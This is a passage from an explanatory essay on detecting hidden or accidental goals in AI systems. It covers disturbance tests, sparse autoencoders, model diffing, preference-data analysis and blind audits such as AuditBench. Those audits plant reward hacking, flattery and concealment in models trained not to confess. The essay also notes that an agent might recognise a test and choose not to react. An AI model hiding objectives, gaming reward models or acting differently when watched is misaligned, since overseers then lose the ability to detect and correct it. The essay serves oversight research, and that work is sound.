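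Powers also applied the analysis to animals that press a lever for food. Suppose an animal keeps its food supply at two pellets a minute and gets one pellet for every ten presses. It will press twenty times a minute. If the experimenter adds one free pellet a minute, the animal should slow to ten presses a minute, and if the experimenter adds two, it should stop. Powers reports that real animals do stop pressing when free food arrives as fast as they usually obtain it. The food supply stays constant across these schedules, but an observer who recorded only presses would see the pressing rate change with each one.

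### What experiments with people have shown

In Powers's experiments, a person moved a stick to control a bar on a screen while a computer pushed the bar up and down at random. Mansell and Carey (2015), in *A perceptual control revolution?*, report that the stick's movements correlated only weakly with the bar's position but strongly with the computer's pushes. They conclude that Powers had found an experimental way to work out a person's goals. This is true for tasks of this kind, but the set-up had already limited the possible goals to things a person can do with a bar on a screen.

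People who can only watch do much worse. In *Control blindness* (2017), Willett, Marken and colleagues showed viewers a 32-second video of two people drawing on a whiteboard, with their pens pulling on opposite ends of a rubber band that had a knot in the middle. The experimenters had told the person on the left to keep the knot over a dot, and they asked viewers to guess this instruction.

| Viewers | Correct guesses |
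|---|---|
| Visitors to a university open day | 0 of about 100 |
| People online who had not seen the demonstration before | 26 of 203 |
| Viewers told to watch the knot | 5 of 40 |
| Viewers told to watch the left-hand pen | 4 of 39 |

Many viewers thought the person was copying or mirroring the other pen, or drawing something, such as two kangaroos boxing or a map of Crete. Telling viewers where to look made almost no difference, though those told to watch the knot estimated they did so only about half the time. In the online study, 68% of viewers found the right answer highly believable once they heard it. So many of them had trouble thinking of the answer, as an overseer does when the target isn't on a list.

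Willett and colleagues then programmed a computer model only to keep the knot over the dot. It accounted for 97% of the variance in the real pen's movements and produced almost the same drawing, although it was not programmed to draw it. The fit improved when the model's target was moved slightly to one side of the dot. They attribute this to the person's viewing angle, which made the knot look as if it was over the dot when it was not. The person was therefore steering where the knot appeared to be, which its measured position only approximated.

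The viewers were probably more perceptive than these results make them look. With the knot halfway between the pens, the only way to keep it still is to mirror the other pen, so "do the opposite of the person on the right" fits the video about as well as the correct answer. A model with the goal of mirroring would have produced much the same drawing. The viewers could not touch the knot, but someone in the room could have distinguished the two explanations by pushing it with a finger. A person controlling the knot would have moved the pen to compensate, while a person mirroring the other pen would not have reacted.

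### Comparing all directions at once

The test still begins with a guess about which quantity is being steered. An overseer with no guess could disturb many recorded variables at once and calculate which combinations vary less than expected. The following example is a new calculation.

Two recorded variables receive independent random disturbances, d₁ and d₂, each with a variance of 1. A system cancels 90% of their sum and splits the correction equally, so it subtracts 0.45(d₁ + d₂) from each variable. The first variable becomes

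$$x_1 = d_1 - 0.45(d_1 + d_2) = 0.55\,d_1 - 0.45\,d_2$$

with a variance of 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. The second variable has the same variance. Their covariance, which was 0 without the system, is now −0.495. The two *covariance matrices*, which list the variances and covariances, are

$$\Sigma_{\text{without}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \Sigma_{\text{with}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.505 & -0.495 \\ -0.495 & 0.505 \end{pmatrix}$$

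For any weights w, the variance of the weighted sum of the variables is wᵀΣw. The overseer therefore looks for the weights that make this ratio as small as possible:

$$\frac{w^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma_{\text{with}}\,w}{w^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma_{\text{without}}\,w}$$

This is a generalized eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation that a computer can do quickly even for hundreds of variables. It returns a full set of independent combinations of the variables, ordered by how much the system has reduced their variance.

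| Quantity | Variance without the system | Variance with the system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two variables | 1 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| Difference of the two | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of the two | 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Any one of 100 variables | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sum of the 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |

The last two rows apply the same rule to 100 variables. An overseer who checked them one at a time would see each variance fall by about 1%, even though the variance of their sum falls by 99%. Checking pairs would hardly help, because the correlation between any two variables is only −0.01.

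The ratios stay the same if the overseer changes the units or replaces the variables with other weighted sums that carry the same information. Unlike the other methods, this one therefore does not depend on which of these descriptions the overseer uses. The overseer has to record enough variables to determine the target, but does not have to choose the right way to combine them.

The method would detect the inverter from the three-switch example. If "on" counts as 1 and "off" as 0, A + B is always 1 when the inverter is running, so the variance of the sum falls from 0.5 to 0. The method would still miss the latch, because the overseer's log does not include switch C.

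The covariance matrix also may not reveal a steered quantity that is a nonlinear combination of the variables. The system that keeps the number of "on" switches even leaves every pair of switches independent, so the matrix doesn't change. The matrix may also stay the same if a system keeps a point on a circle around the origin but lets it move freely along the circle. With a radius of √2, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0, as they might without the system. Adding the squares of the coordinates to the record would reveal this target, but the number of extra columns grows quickly as variables are added and formulas get more complicated.

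A target whose preferred value moves can also escape detection. In another of Kennaway's simulations, the set point varied at random as much as the disturbance did, and the controlled quantity followed the set point with a correlation of 0.998. The quantity's variance would be about 1 with or without the controller, so its variance does not reveal the control. But its correlation with the disturbance was only −0.03, so an overseer who applies the disturbances and records their values can look for combinations that do not correlate with them.

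### Loss of variety, and the cost of supposing a goal

An overseer can also look for lost variety without specifying any formula. The natural measure is *entropy*, which for equally likely outcomes is the base-2 logarithm of their number. Three random switches have an entropy of 3 bits. The even-number rule reduces this to 2 bits. If the overseer can't explain the missing bit, some system may be steering a combination of the switches.

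With twenty switches, the overseer could count repeated records. If all 1,048,576 combinations are equally likely, 5,000 records should contain about 12 matching pairs. If a rule excludes half of the combinations, there should be about 24. That difference is large enough to raise suspicion before the overseer has tested any of the million possible rules, but it doesn't identify the rule. The method also becomes impractical for larger records, since a hundred switches would require on the order of 10¹⁵ records.

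Any wide search will find some quantities that look steady only by chance. With 100 variables and only 50 records, there are always combinations that did not vary. Yudkowsky's requirement that a supposed goal shorten the total description can guard against this. If the preferences are unknown, the observer infers them from some of the evidence, then checks whether using them to predict further outcomes shortens the description of those outcomes by more than the length of the preferences themselves.

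In the 100-variable example, an overseer who knows the weights and how strongly the system corrects the weighted sum can predict each new record about 2.6 bits better than one who assumes there is no system. If specifying the weights takes 1,000 bits, the total gain in prediction exceeds that after about 385 records. A simple rule such as "add them all up" might take only 20 bits to specify, so eight records would be enough. An overseer therefore needs more evidence to detect a target without a short definition, but can still detect it if the system steers it consistently for long enough.

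Yudkowsky adds that no simpler explanation should account for the behaviour equally well. If a coin always comes up heads, it is pointless to say that it wants to. He thinks describing a system as optimizing is most useful when people can disturb the system and cannot predict its next steps in detail, but can still predict a narrow final outcome. The test for the controlled variable is designed to create this situation.

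### When a backup would do the same job

The covariance method compares records made with and without the system. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Daniel Filan argues that such comparisons can give absurd results. He imagines playing Go well and trying to win, unaware that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him. If Filan disappears or starts to play badly, Shin will take over and play even better. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, so the comparison would imply that he is optimizing to lose. The argument adapts a thought experiment associated with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a person chooses to commit a murder, unaided by a brain implant that would have forced them to commit it if they had not chosen to.

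The same thing can happen in the two-variable example. Suppose that whenever the overseer unplugs the system, a backup takes over and cancels 95% of the sum, where the system cancels 90%. The variance of the sum is 0.02 with the system and 0.005 without it, a ratio of 4, so the system seems to make the sum less stable. Replacing the system's actions with random ones, which earlier ruled out the mouse and the black hole, may also fail, because Shin would step in if the moves were bad.

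Disturbing the quantity itself works better because the system stays in place. If the overseer adds 10 to the first variable, the sum rises by only 1 instead of 10, and the overseer can see that the system has subtracted 4.5 from each variable while the backup has done nothing. The overseer has to check whose actions changed, because the backup could also have cancelled the disturbance. The same check handles the black hole, because the mouse can end up there without changing its moves. Filan notes that Flint's definition, which also relies on disturbances, seems to handle the Go example correctly, though perhaps only against a weaker opponent.

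The drawback of this solution is that the overseer has to know what the disturbance would have done if nothing had opposed it, and can no longer find out by removing the system. In the example, the overseer can work this out with simple addition, but for a change to a large company's software or a user's opinions, the estimate could be very uncertain.

One reply to Filan raises a problem that disturbances do not fully solve. Alice likes paintings and regularly presses a button that she believes creates them, based on overwhelming but fabricated evidence, when it actually destroys them. An observer who looked only at the results would conclude that she wants to destroy paintings. The test would at least avoid this mistake if she never sees the results, because adding or removing real paintings would not change how often she presses the button. But it would find her actual goal only if the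 experimenter disturbed her beliefs about the paintings. The reply concludes that an observer has to recover the agent's own view of the world, which leads back to ontology identification.

### Applying the test to trained AI systems

Powers, Kennaway, and Willett and colleagues studied people and simple simulated controllers, so their results do not show how well the test would work on a trained AI system. Williams and colleagues filtered their booking assistant's training data, and the filter acted as a disturbance of this kind, but they designed it as a safety measure and did not use it to search for unknown targets.

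Software agents are in some ways easier to test than people, because an overseer can return an agent to the same starting point, change one thing, and repeat this thousands of times. Suppose a coding agent works for several hours in an isolated environment where the overseer records 200 quantities, such as free disk space, file permissions and the number of running processes. The overseer could change random combinations of these quantities and calculate which combinations the agent restores. This could reveal, for example, that the agent was maintaining the total number of copies of a file across several folders, even if no one had guessed this beforehand, as long as the overseer recorded the number in each folder.

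Most of the steered quantities such a search found would be harmless. A competent agent restores deleted source code because it needs the code for its task, so the overseer would have to separate ordinary intermediate aims from unexpected ones. The agent might also recognize an unexplained change as a test and choose not to reverse it.

For other systems, the main problem is how long each test takes. If a recommender steers its users' tastes over several months, an experimenter may have to wait months to see whether a disturbance fades. A chatbot that answers a single question cannot correct a disturbance later, and the steering may take place only during training, as may have happened with GPT-4o's sycophancy. In that case, each test requires another training run, so developers could disturb far fewer quantities than in a software environment.

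## Finding a steered quantity inside the model or its training data

If each disturbance takes months or another training run, an overseer can look for candidate quantities in the existing model and its training data. A system that plans around a quantity has to compute something related to it, so the quantity may be detectable in the network's internal activity. The training data may also show what the developers rewarded without noticing. Both sources can supply candidates that nobody would have thought to list, but someone eventually has to work out what each candidate is.

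### Splitting activity into features

At each layer, a language model represents every token of a text as a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number in the list usually has no clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few *features*, which here are directions in the model's internal activity. Unlike a labelled probe, it learns without labels. *SAGE* (2025) gives the usual formulas:

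$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_e) \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here x is the model's activity, f lists how strongly each feature is present, and x̂ is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and the b terms are constants. Training looks for the weights and constants that minimize

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

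The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the strengths of all the features, so it favours reconstructions that use few of them.

Suppose the activity consists of two numbers and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activity (1.2, 1.6) is 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, which gives a penalty of 2.8λ. It is also twice the third direction, which gives a penalty of 2λ. If a network often combines two quantities in this proportion, training will therefore tend to give the combination its own feature, even though nobody proposed the formula. This could reveal an omitted combination. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns, mentions early versions that learned to represent edges from images alone.

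The penalty may also hide some steered quantities. According to *DECODE* (2026), fewer than 1% of features are typically active on any one input. But a steered quantity may have a value on every input. For example, a chatbot might keep a running estimate of how much the user will like its reply. A feature for this estimate would incur the penalty on every input, so training might instead spread the estimate across many other features.

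### Features that resist naming

A trained sparse autoencoder provides a numbered list of directions, or features, and someone still has to find out what each one represents. *DECODE* gives 16,384 to 262,144 features as the typical range. At one minute per feature, one person would need about 4,400 hours to go through the longest list.

Researchers therefore usually have a language model name the features. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) collected the texts that activated each feature and used GPT-4o to interpret them. GPT-4o interpreted feature 58353 as structured, analytical content about calculations, programming or mathematical reasoning. A label this broad could be accurate without letting a reader predict which mathematical texts activate the feature.

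Some features may have no better label. *DECODE* describes "incoherent splitting", in which two features divide a topic along an arbitrary boundary. For example, each might respond to a different subset of mathematical terms, with no discernible difference between the subsets. The natural explanation is a flaw in the autoencoder, but the two lists of terms would look the same if the features reflected a distinction that people have no concept for. An overseer could test this by changing one feature at a time. If the two changes affect the model's behaviour differently, the model uses the distinction, even if no one can describe it.

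Sparse autoencoders never learn features for other structure. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) gives two possible reasons. One is that a network may have an extremely large number of very rare features. Training minimizes the average error, so a feature active on one token in a million has to be about 32 times as strong as one active on one token in a thousand to reduce the error by the same amount. The autoencoder could therefore easily miss a target that matters only in unusual situations.

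The other reason is that some quantities need more than one dimension. For example, a network might represent the hour of the day as a position on a circle. If only one feature can be active at a time, an autoencoder needs 32 separate directions to keep the squared error below 1% all the way around. Each direction might get a sensible name, such as "early afternoon", but no single direction would represent the whole circle.

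Researchers use the term "dark matter" for the part of a model's activity that an autoencoder leaves unexplained. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose autoencoders for the model Gemma-2-9b with ones trained only on clinical text. The clinical ones left a smaller error, and more of that error was nonlinear, meaning that adding more directions of the usual kind would not capture it. Training on a narrower subject can therefore recover some dark matter, but somebody has to choose the subject, which is hard if nobody has thought of the steered quantity.

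### Comparing a model with its earlier self

A model has most of its features before developers fine-tune it, so comparing the model before and after fine-tuning can narrow the search to what the training changed. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) contrasts this approach with ordinary behavioural tests, which require knowing what to look for.

A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models together. It learns a direction in each model for every feature, and if the direction in the earlier model has zero length, the feature appears to be new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) identifies two reasons a feature can wrongly appear new. The sparsity penalty can shrink the earlier model's direction to zero even though that model uses it. The earlier model can also represent the same concept through a combination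 of other features.

Crosscoders can also miss real changes. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard version struggles when fine-tuning affects only a narrow range of behaviour. They changed the training objective to prioritise directions that differ between the models. Across ten test models with planted changes, including false facts and secret words, their version reliably found directions that caused the new behaviour.

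Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, developed a simpler comparison that needs only the models' outputs. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token v in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*. They calculate how much fine-tuning has raised each score after a text x:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

Researchers run the original and fine-tuned models on ordinary web text, by default the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 passages. At each of these 30,000 positions, they record the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then list the tokens that come up most often. A model fine-tuned on baking texts may give "cake" a higher score even in a passage about something else.

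This resembles the word count that could have caught the goblins, but it is more sensitive, because a word's score can rise even if the model never writes it. It can also reveal unintended side effects of training. Kocher and colleagues tested a model fine-tuned on false claims about cakes and about comments in code. When they grouped tokens whose scores tended to rise together, one group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters. The training documents had headings in capitals, and the model had picked up the style.

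The result of any such comparison depends on which earlier model is used. GPT-5.5's predecessor already mentioned goblins unusually often, so comparing the two would have shown only the increase. If a target was already present in the earlier model and had not become stronger or weaker since, the comparison would not reveal it.

Tests with planted changes may also make the method look better than it is, because, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports, training on a single narrow topic leaves marks that are easy to read. Kocher and colleagues made their tests harder by mixing in up to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text. Their method beat the earlier paper's at every ratio, in the share of relevant tokens and in how well an automated investigator could identify the topic.

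### What preference data reward

An overseer can also look for unintended rewards in the data before training starts. Developers often train chat models on *preference data*, in which a person compares two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. The usual check is to test suspected influences, such as length or flattery. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, begin without suspects:

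1. They convert each response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences, with 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair.
2. They show GPT-5 five pairs in which a feature is strong and ask what distinguishes the responses. A smaller model applies this description to 300 new pairs, and they keep the feature only if its answers correlate significantly with the feature's strength.
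3. They estimate how much each remaining feature changes a response's chance of winning when length is held constant.

They applied the method to seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tulu 3 mixture and a collection from Reddit. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. The table lists some of the preferences they found.

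| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
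| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 | 18% |

Someone checking a list of suspected quantities would probably miss the result for sustainability. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that the responses had brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant. The annotators' politics do not seem to explain the result, since 75% of them describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A model trained on these choices could still learn to avoid sustainability where it is relevant.

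On LMArena, the refusals that people voted against were often appropriate responses to toxic requests. Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores did not measurably fall. The third step shows only a correlation, but by changing the data and observing a change in the trained model, they showed that training does pick up this preference. They did not test whether a chatbot trained with such a reward model would steer anything.

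The method can also show which qualities training on a dataset cannot reward. For example, if the two responses in every pair are equally formal, people's choices contain no direct information about formality. The responses in PRISM differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while those in Community Alignment differ more in the topics and values they cover.

English descriptions cover much, but not all, of what the data reward. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the sparse features predicted people's choices with an average score of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. By the paper's calculation, the features capture 67% of the reward model's advantage over guessing. The remainder could include concepts that the features miss, but there is no reason to assume that it consists of them, and some of it is information that the embeddings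 lose.

The second step also removes the features that an overseer looking for missing concepts would want. If a feature has no accurate description, it fails the test and is left out of the later analysis. This makes sense for a method meant to give developers readable results, but an overseer could run the third step on the rejected features too and look closely at any that strongly affected people's choices.

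*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) analyses preferences from PRISM and Community Alignment. It represents what the users have in common as a single direction in a reward model's activity. It then compares this direction with a list of eleven named concepts, using 10,000 random directions to judge which similarities could be due to chance. For a more open search, it separately compares the direction with the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder.

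Comparing against random directions guards well against false matches, but a real match may still explain very little of the direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 with a named concept would be far larger than expected by chance. But if all eleven concepts were at right angles to each other and each had a cosine of 0.1 with the direction, together they would account for only 11% of its squared length.

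### The 2025 audit for a hidden objective

Researchers can test these methods with a *blind audit*, in which investigators look for a planted goal or behaviour without knowing what it is. Anthropic ran the best-known one for its 2025 study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. According to Kocher and colleagues, the researchers gave a model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, then trained it to hide them. One was that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even where it is inappropriate. Others concerned colour words in Spanish and the atomic numbers of chemical elements.

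The researchers planted the beliefs by training the model on invented documents. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example of the fictional background for such documents. It describes a University of Oxford study of more than 500 reward models, several replications, and a late-night television segment about chocolate recipes. The hidden objective was *reward hacking*, which here meant exploiting the supposed errors of reward models to get higher scores.

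This objective is useful for testing overseers because from outside it looks like dozens of unrelated habits, while for a model that holds the beliefs it amounts to one rule, "do what reward models like". An auditor who found the chocolate and the atomic numbers could record two quirks without seeing what connected them.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective. Kocher and colleagues add that even tens of researcher-hours were not enough for every team. Four teams are too few to estimate how often such audits succeed with any precision, since a standard 95% confidence interval for three successes in four attempts is 19% to 99%.

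People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Anthropic later gave the same task to an automated investigator. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent found the objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions, and often fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% would produce at least one success about 43% of the time, so pooling many runs helped surprisingly little. Either the agents tended to fail in the same way, or the right answer was hard to tell from the wrong ones.

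The most useful tools in these runs were interpretability tools, which read the model's internal activity, and a search of the training data by meaning. The search is much less likely to help with an accidental target. In this audit, the training data contained documents describing the false beliefs, so an investigator who found the right one had mostly found the answer. No document in OpenAI's training data would have described GPT-4o's sycophancy as something the thumbs ratings rewarded.

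Kocher and colleagues tried their comparison of outputs on an open copy of the model. In one pass, without any hypotheses, it found tokens related to about a third of the 52 beliefs. The highest-ranked tokens included "chocolate", the programming language "Kotlin" and several chemical elements, although those at the very top were mostly variants of "AI", the theme of all the beliefs. The colour words appeared only when the researchers switched to Spanish or multilingual text, so the choice of text affects what the method can find. The researchers also matched the tokens to beliefs they already knew. An auditor who saw only "math" would have had trouble guessing the related belief, which was that reward models favour responses saying math can be difficult.

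### How the training method affects an audit

Researchers can't tell from a single planted objective which auditing methods work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, a set of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, loyalty to Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. For each behaviour, they trained some models on documents that described it and others on conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

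The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

| Additional tool | Success rate over all models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
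| Continuing raw text, with automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with automatically generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply, with automatically generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, if the agent writes the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations collected by another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Pushing internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

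The training method mattered as much as the tool. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, but in only 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger kind. The best tool in the table, continuing raw text, worked in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on the conversation-trained models, which is lower than the overall rate for an agent with no additional tool. Continuing raw text therefore seems to work mainly by getting models to recite something like their training documents.

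Tools that read or change internal activity had mixed results. On document-trained models with weaker concealment, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With stronger concealment, they lowered it slightly. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average but helped in some cases. On one model sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded once in 16 runs without an extra tool and eight times with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it toward AI policy. Activation oracles, which answer questions about internal activity, led to 14 successes on the same model.

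In other cases the tool found the evidence but the agent misinterpreted it. One planted behaviour was to become drastically peppier over the course of a conversation. Petri's summaries described the growing enthusiasm directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy, a more familiar concept, and gave the wrong answer. The same mistake seems even more likely with a target that, unlike this one, has no short description in English.

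The sparse autoencoder tool also used a language model to discard positions in the text where the active features did not seem to share a theme. Sheshadri and colleagues reasoned that incoherent features were probably noise, and chose the cut-off that worked best on a set of development models. The behaviours in that set could all be described in English, so the filter may well suit AuditBench but be a bad choice for finding a missing concept.

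These success rates determine how much an overseer can conclude from an audit that finds nothing. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and uses a method that never gives a false alarm. If the method finds 86.6% of such behaviours, a negative result lowers the probability to 12%. If it finds 22.2%, the probability falls only to 44%. AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every model has a planted behaviour and an auditor isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses. A later blind audit by Anthropic addresses this by including harmless models. A human auditor working with an automated agent had to decide which of five models were saboteurs, and three of them were. Flipping a coin for each model would get all five right once in 32 attempts on average.

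### Behaviours that nobody planted

AuditBench also produced an accidental test of finding a behaviour that nobody had listed in advance. The researchers used a language model to scan 11,060 transcripts for anything strange apart from the planted behaviours. They found one reproducible problem, which was easy to recognize once the scan had flagged it. Models finished their answer and then invented the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts, almost always with models given the stronger concealment training. The cause was a bug that had put a user's message in place of the model's answer in 11.2% of the training pairs. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst model fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

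*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for such behaviours systematically. It collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. A language model flags unexpected behaviour and then designs 5 to 15 experiments that each edit the prompt and measure how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the program renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30.

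They then tested whether tools that read internal activity help explain these natural behaviours. An agent saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders had all helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours, but none of them improved these predictions. One reason is that the tools' output rarely linked a cause to its effect. The descriptions from natural language autoencoders did so explicitly for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes making such tools useful to automated investigators as an open problem.

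This result is a reason not to rely on success with planted behaviours, but it doesn't show that the tools are useless for finding targets. The agent already knew which behaviour to explain and could read the conversation, whereas an overseer with no candidates might benefit from a tool that only suggested a topic. Also, an unexpected behaviour is not necessarily steering.

For their main test, Karvonen and colleagues also filtered out unstable behaviours, such as a character's name changing from "Sarah" to "Anna" after a slight rewording. They did not expect anyone to predict these from properties of the model that people can currently describe. Most such changes are probably meaningless, but if a system were steering something through choices that seem random to people, this filter would remove the evidence. The researchers report that their conclusions were much the same without the filters.

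### Would an accidental goal fit into English?

The audits provide fairly good evidence that investigators can find a target that somebody could have listed but did not, but little evidence about targets that people have no concept for. In the 2025 audit and AuditBench, the auditors knew there was something to find. The researchers who planted it had first written it down in English, and they also needed an English description to score the answers.

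One reply is that these are the realistic cases. A language model learns its concepts from human text, and fine-tuning takes only a small fraction of the computation used in the original training. Kocher and colleagues expect fine-tuning mostly to change the emphasis of behaviour the model already has. If so, a goal that arises by accident will probably be something familiar, such as a wish to please, and an investigator with a large vocabulary and enough time should be able to name it. The published cases of accidental goals fit this view. However, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* notes that conclusive evidence that fine-tuning mainly repurposes existing abilities is still lacking.

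The reply is plausible for a model's concepts, but less so for the quantity that training rewards. A reward model typically scores a response by taking a weighted sum of thousands of numbers in its internal activity. Like the chatbot's weighted sum of 1,000 features, this score may have no short description. The results from preference data suggest that an English description might capture most of the score, but not all of it. It is unknown whether a trained model also steers the part that the description misses. The reply is also weaker for systems that learn mainly by trial and error, such as AlphaZero, which developed chess concepts that were new to grandmasters.

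### An audit with a target that resists description

Researchers could test the harder case directly by planting a target that has a short definition inside a network but none in English. They might proceed as follows:

1. Take a language model with a sparse autoencoder and look for features that resist naming. Several people and several language models would describe each feature from examples, and the researchers would keep it only if no description of up to 50 words predicted its strength in new texts much better than chance. A classifier trained on thousands of examples should still be able to predict it, which would rule out noise.
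2. Reward a second model, which edits long documents over many steps, for keeping this feature strong in the text, along with ordinary rewards for useful edits. Mix in plenty of ordinary training data so that the change leaves no obvious trace.
3. Check that the second model is really steering. If an experimenter rewrites a paragraph so that the feature becomes weaker, the model's later edits should make it strong again, and those of a model without the extra reward should not.
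4. Train comparison models in the same way, some with a target that is easy to describe and some with random rewards.
5. Give all of these models to auditors who don't know whether any particular one has a target.

For each model, the auditors would first judge whether it steers some unexplained quantity, which they would not have to name. They would then see 100 pairs of new documents and predict which document in each pair the model would try harder to change. Someone guessing at random would get 60 or more right only about 3% of the time, so a score that high could show that an auditor had learned to recognize the target, even if the auditor could not define it.

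The test would favour different methods from those that AuditBench favours. Getting a model to recite its training documents would reveal nothing, because no document would describe the target. Auditors might detect the target by searching for combinations of variables that the model restores after a disturbance. They might also detect it by comparing the model's internal activity before and after training, if they kept the features they could not name. If auditors detected both kinds of target equally often, the lack of a name would matter less than it seems to. If they detected only the target that was easy to describe, the difference would give a first estimate of how much the success of current audits depends on having words for the target.

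## Limits of any search, and safeguards that do not need the target named

Auditors who could recognize a target they had no name for would still have to decide which quantities count as possible targets. If they count every quantity, they will find that every system steers something, but if they count only some, a search that finds nothing rules out only those. An overseer can choose how many quantities to include but can't avoid this trade-off, so it also needs safeguards that limit the harm when a search fails.

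### Why every system steers something

Suppose a faulty calculator adds 3 to every sum. The number it displays, minus the correct sum, minus 3, is zero for every pair of inputs. If someone changes an input, this result returns to zero, but not if random digits replace the calculator's output. By the tests that exposed the latch, the calculator is steering this quantity. Anyone can construct such a quantity for a device with a fixed rule by measuring the gap between what the device does and what its rule prescribes. MEG has the same problem when its target variables include the system's own actions.

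The usual defence is to prefer simple targets. The calculator's quantity takes about as long to describe as the calculator's rule, so calling it a goal explains nothing more. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found that a preference for simplicity does not reveal what an agent wants if the agent may also make mistakes. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward and a *planner*, the procedure that turns the reward into actions, with all its biases and errors. Any reward fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. For a chess player who plays well, at least four pairs fit:

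| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses good moves for its reward | Winning |
| Chooses bad moves for its reward | Losing |
| Plays these moves whatever the reward is | None |
| Takes the action with the most immediate reward | 1 for each move the player would in fact make, 0 for any other |

The four pairs predict the same moves in every position, so watching more games won't separate them.

Ruling out pairs by simplicity doesn't help much either. A short program can apply the planner to the reward in any pair that fits and get the behaviour. Another short program can turn the behaviour into the pair in the third or fourth row. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and these programs take 200 bits together, the pairs in those rows each take at most 1,000,200 bits. The second row only adds two minus signs to the first, so it is almost as simple.

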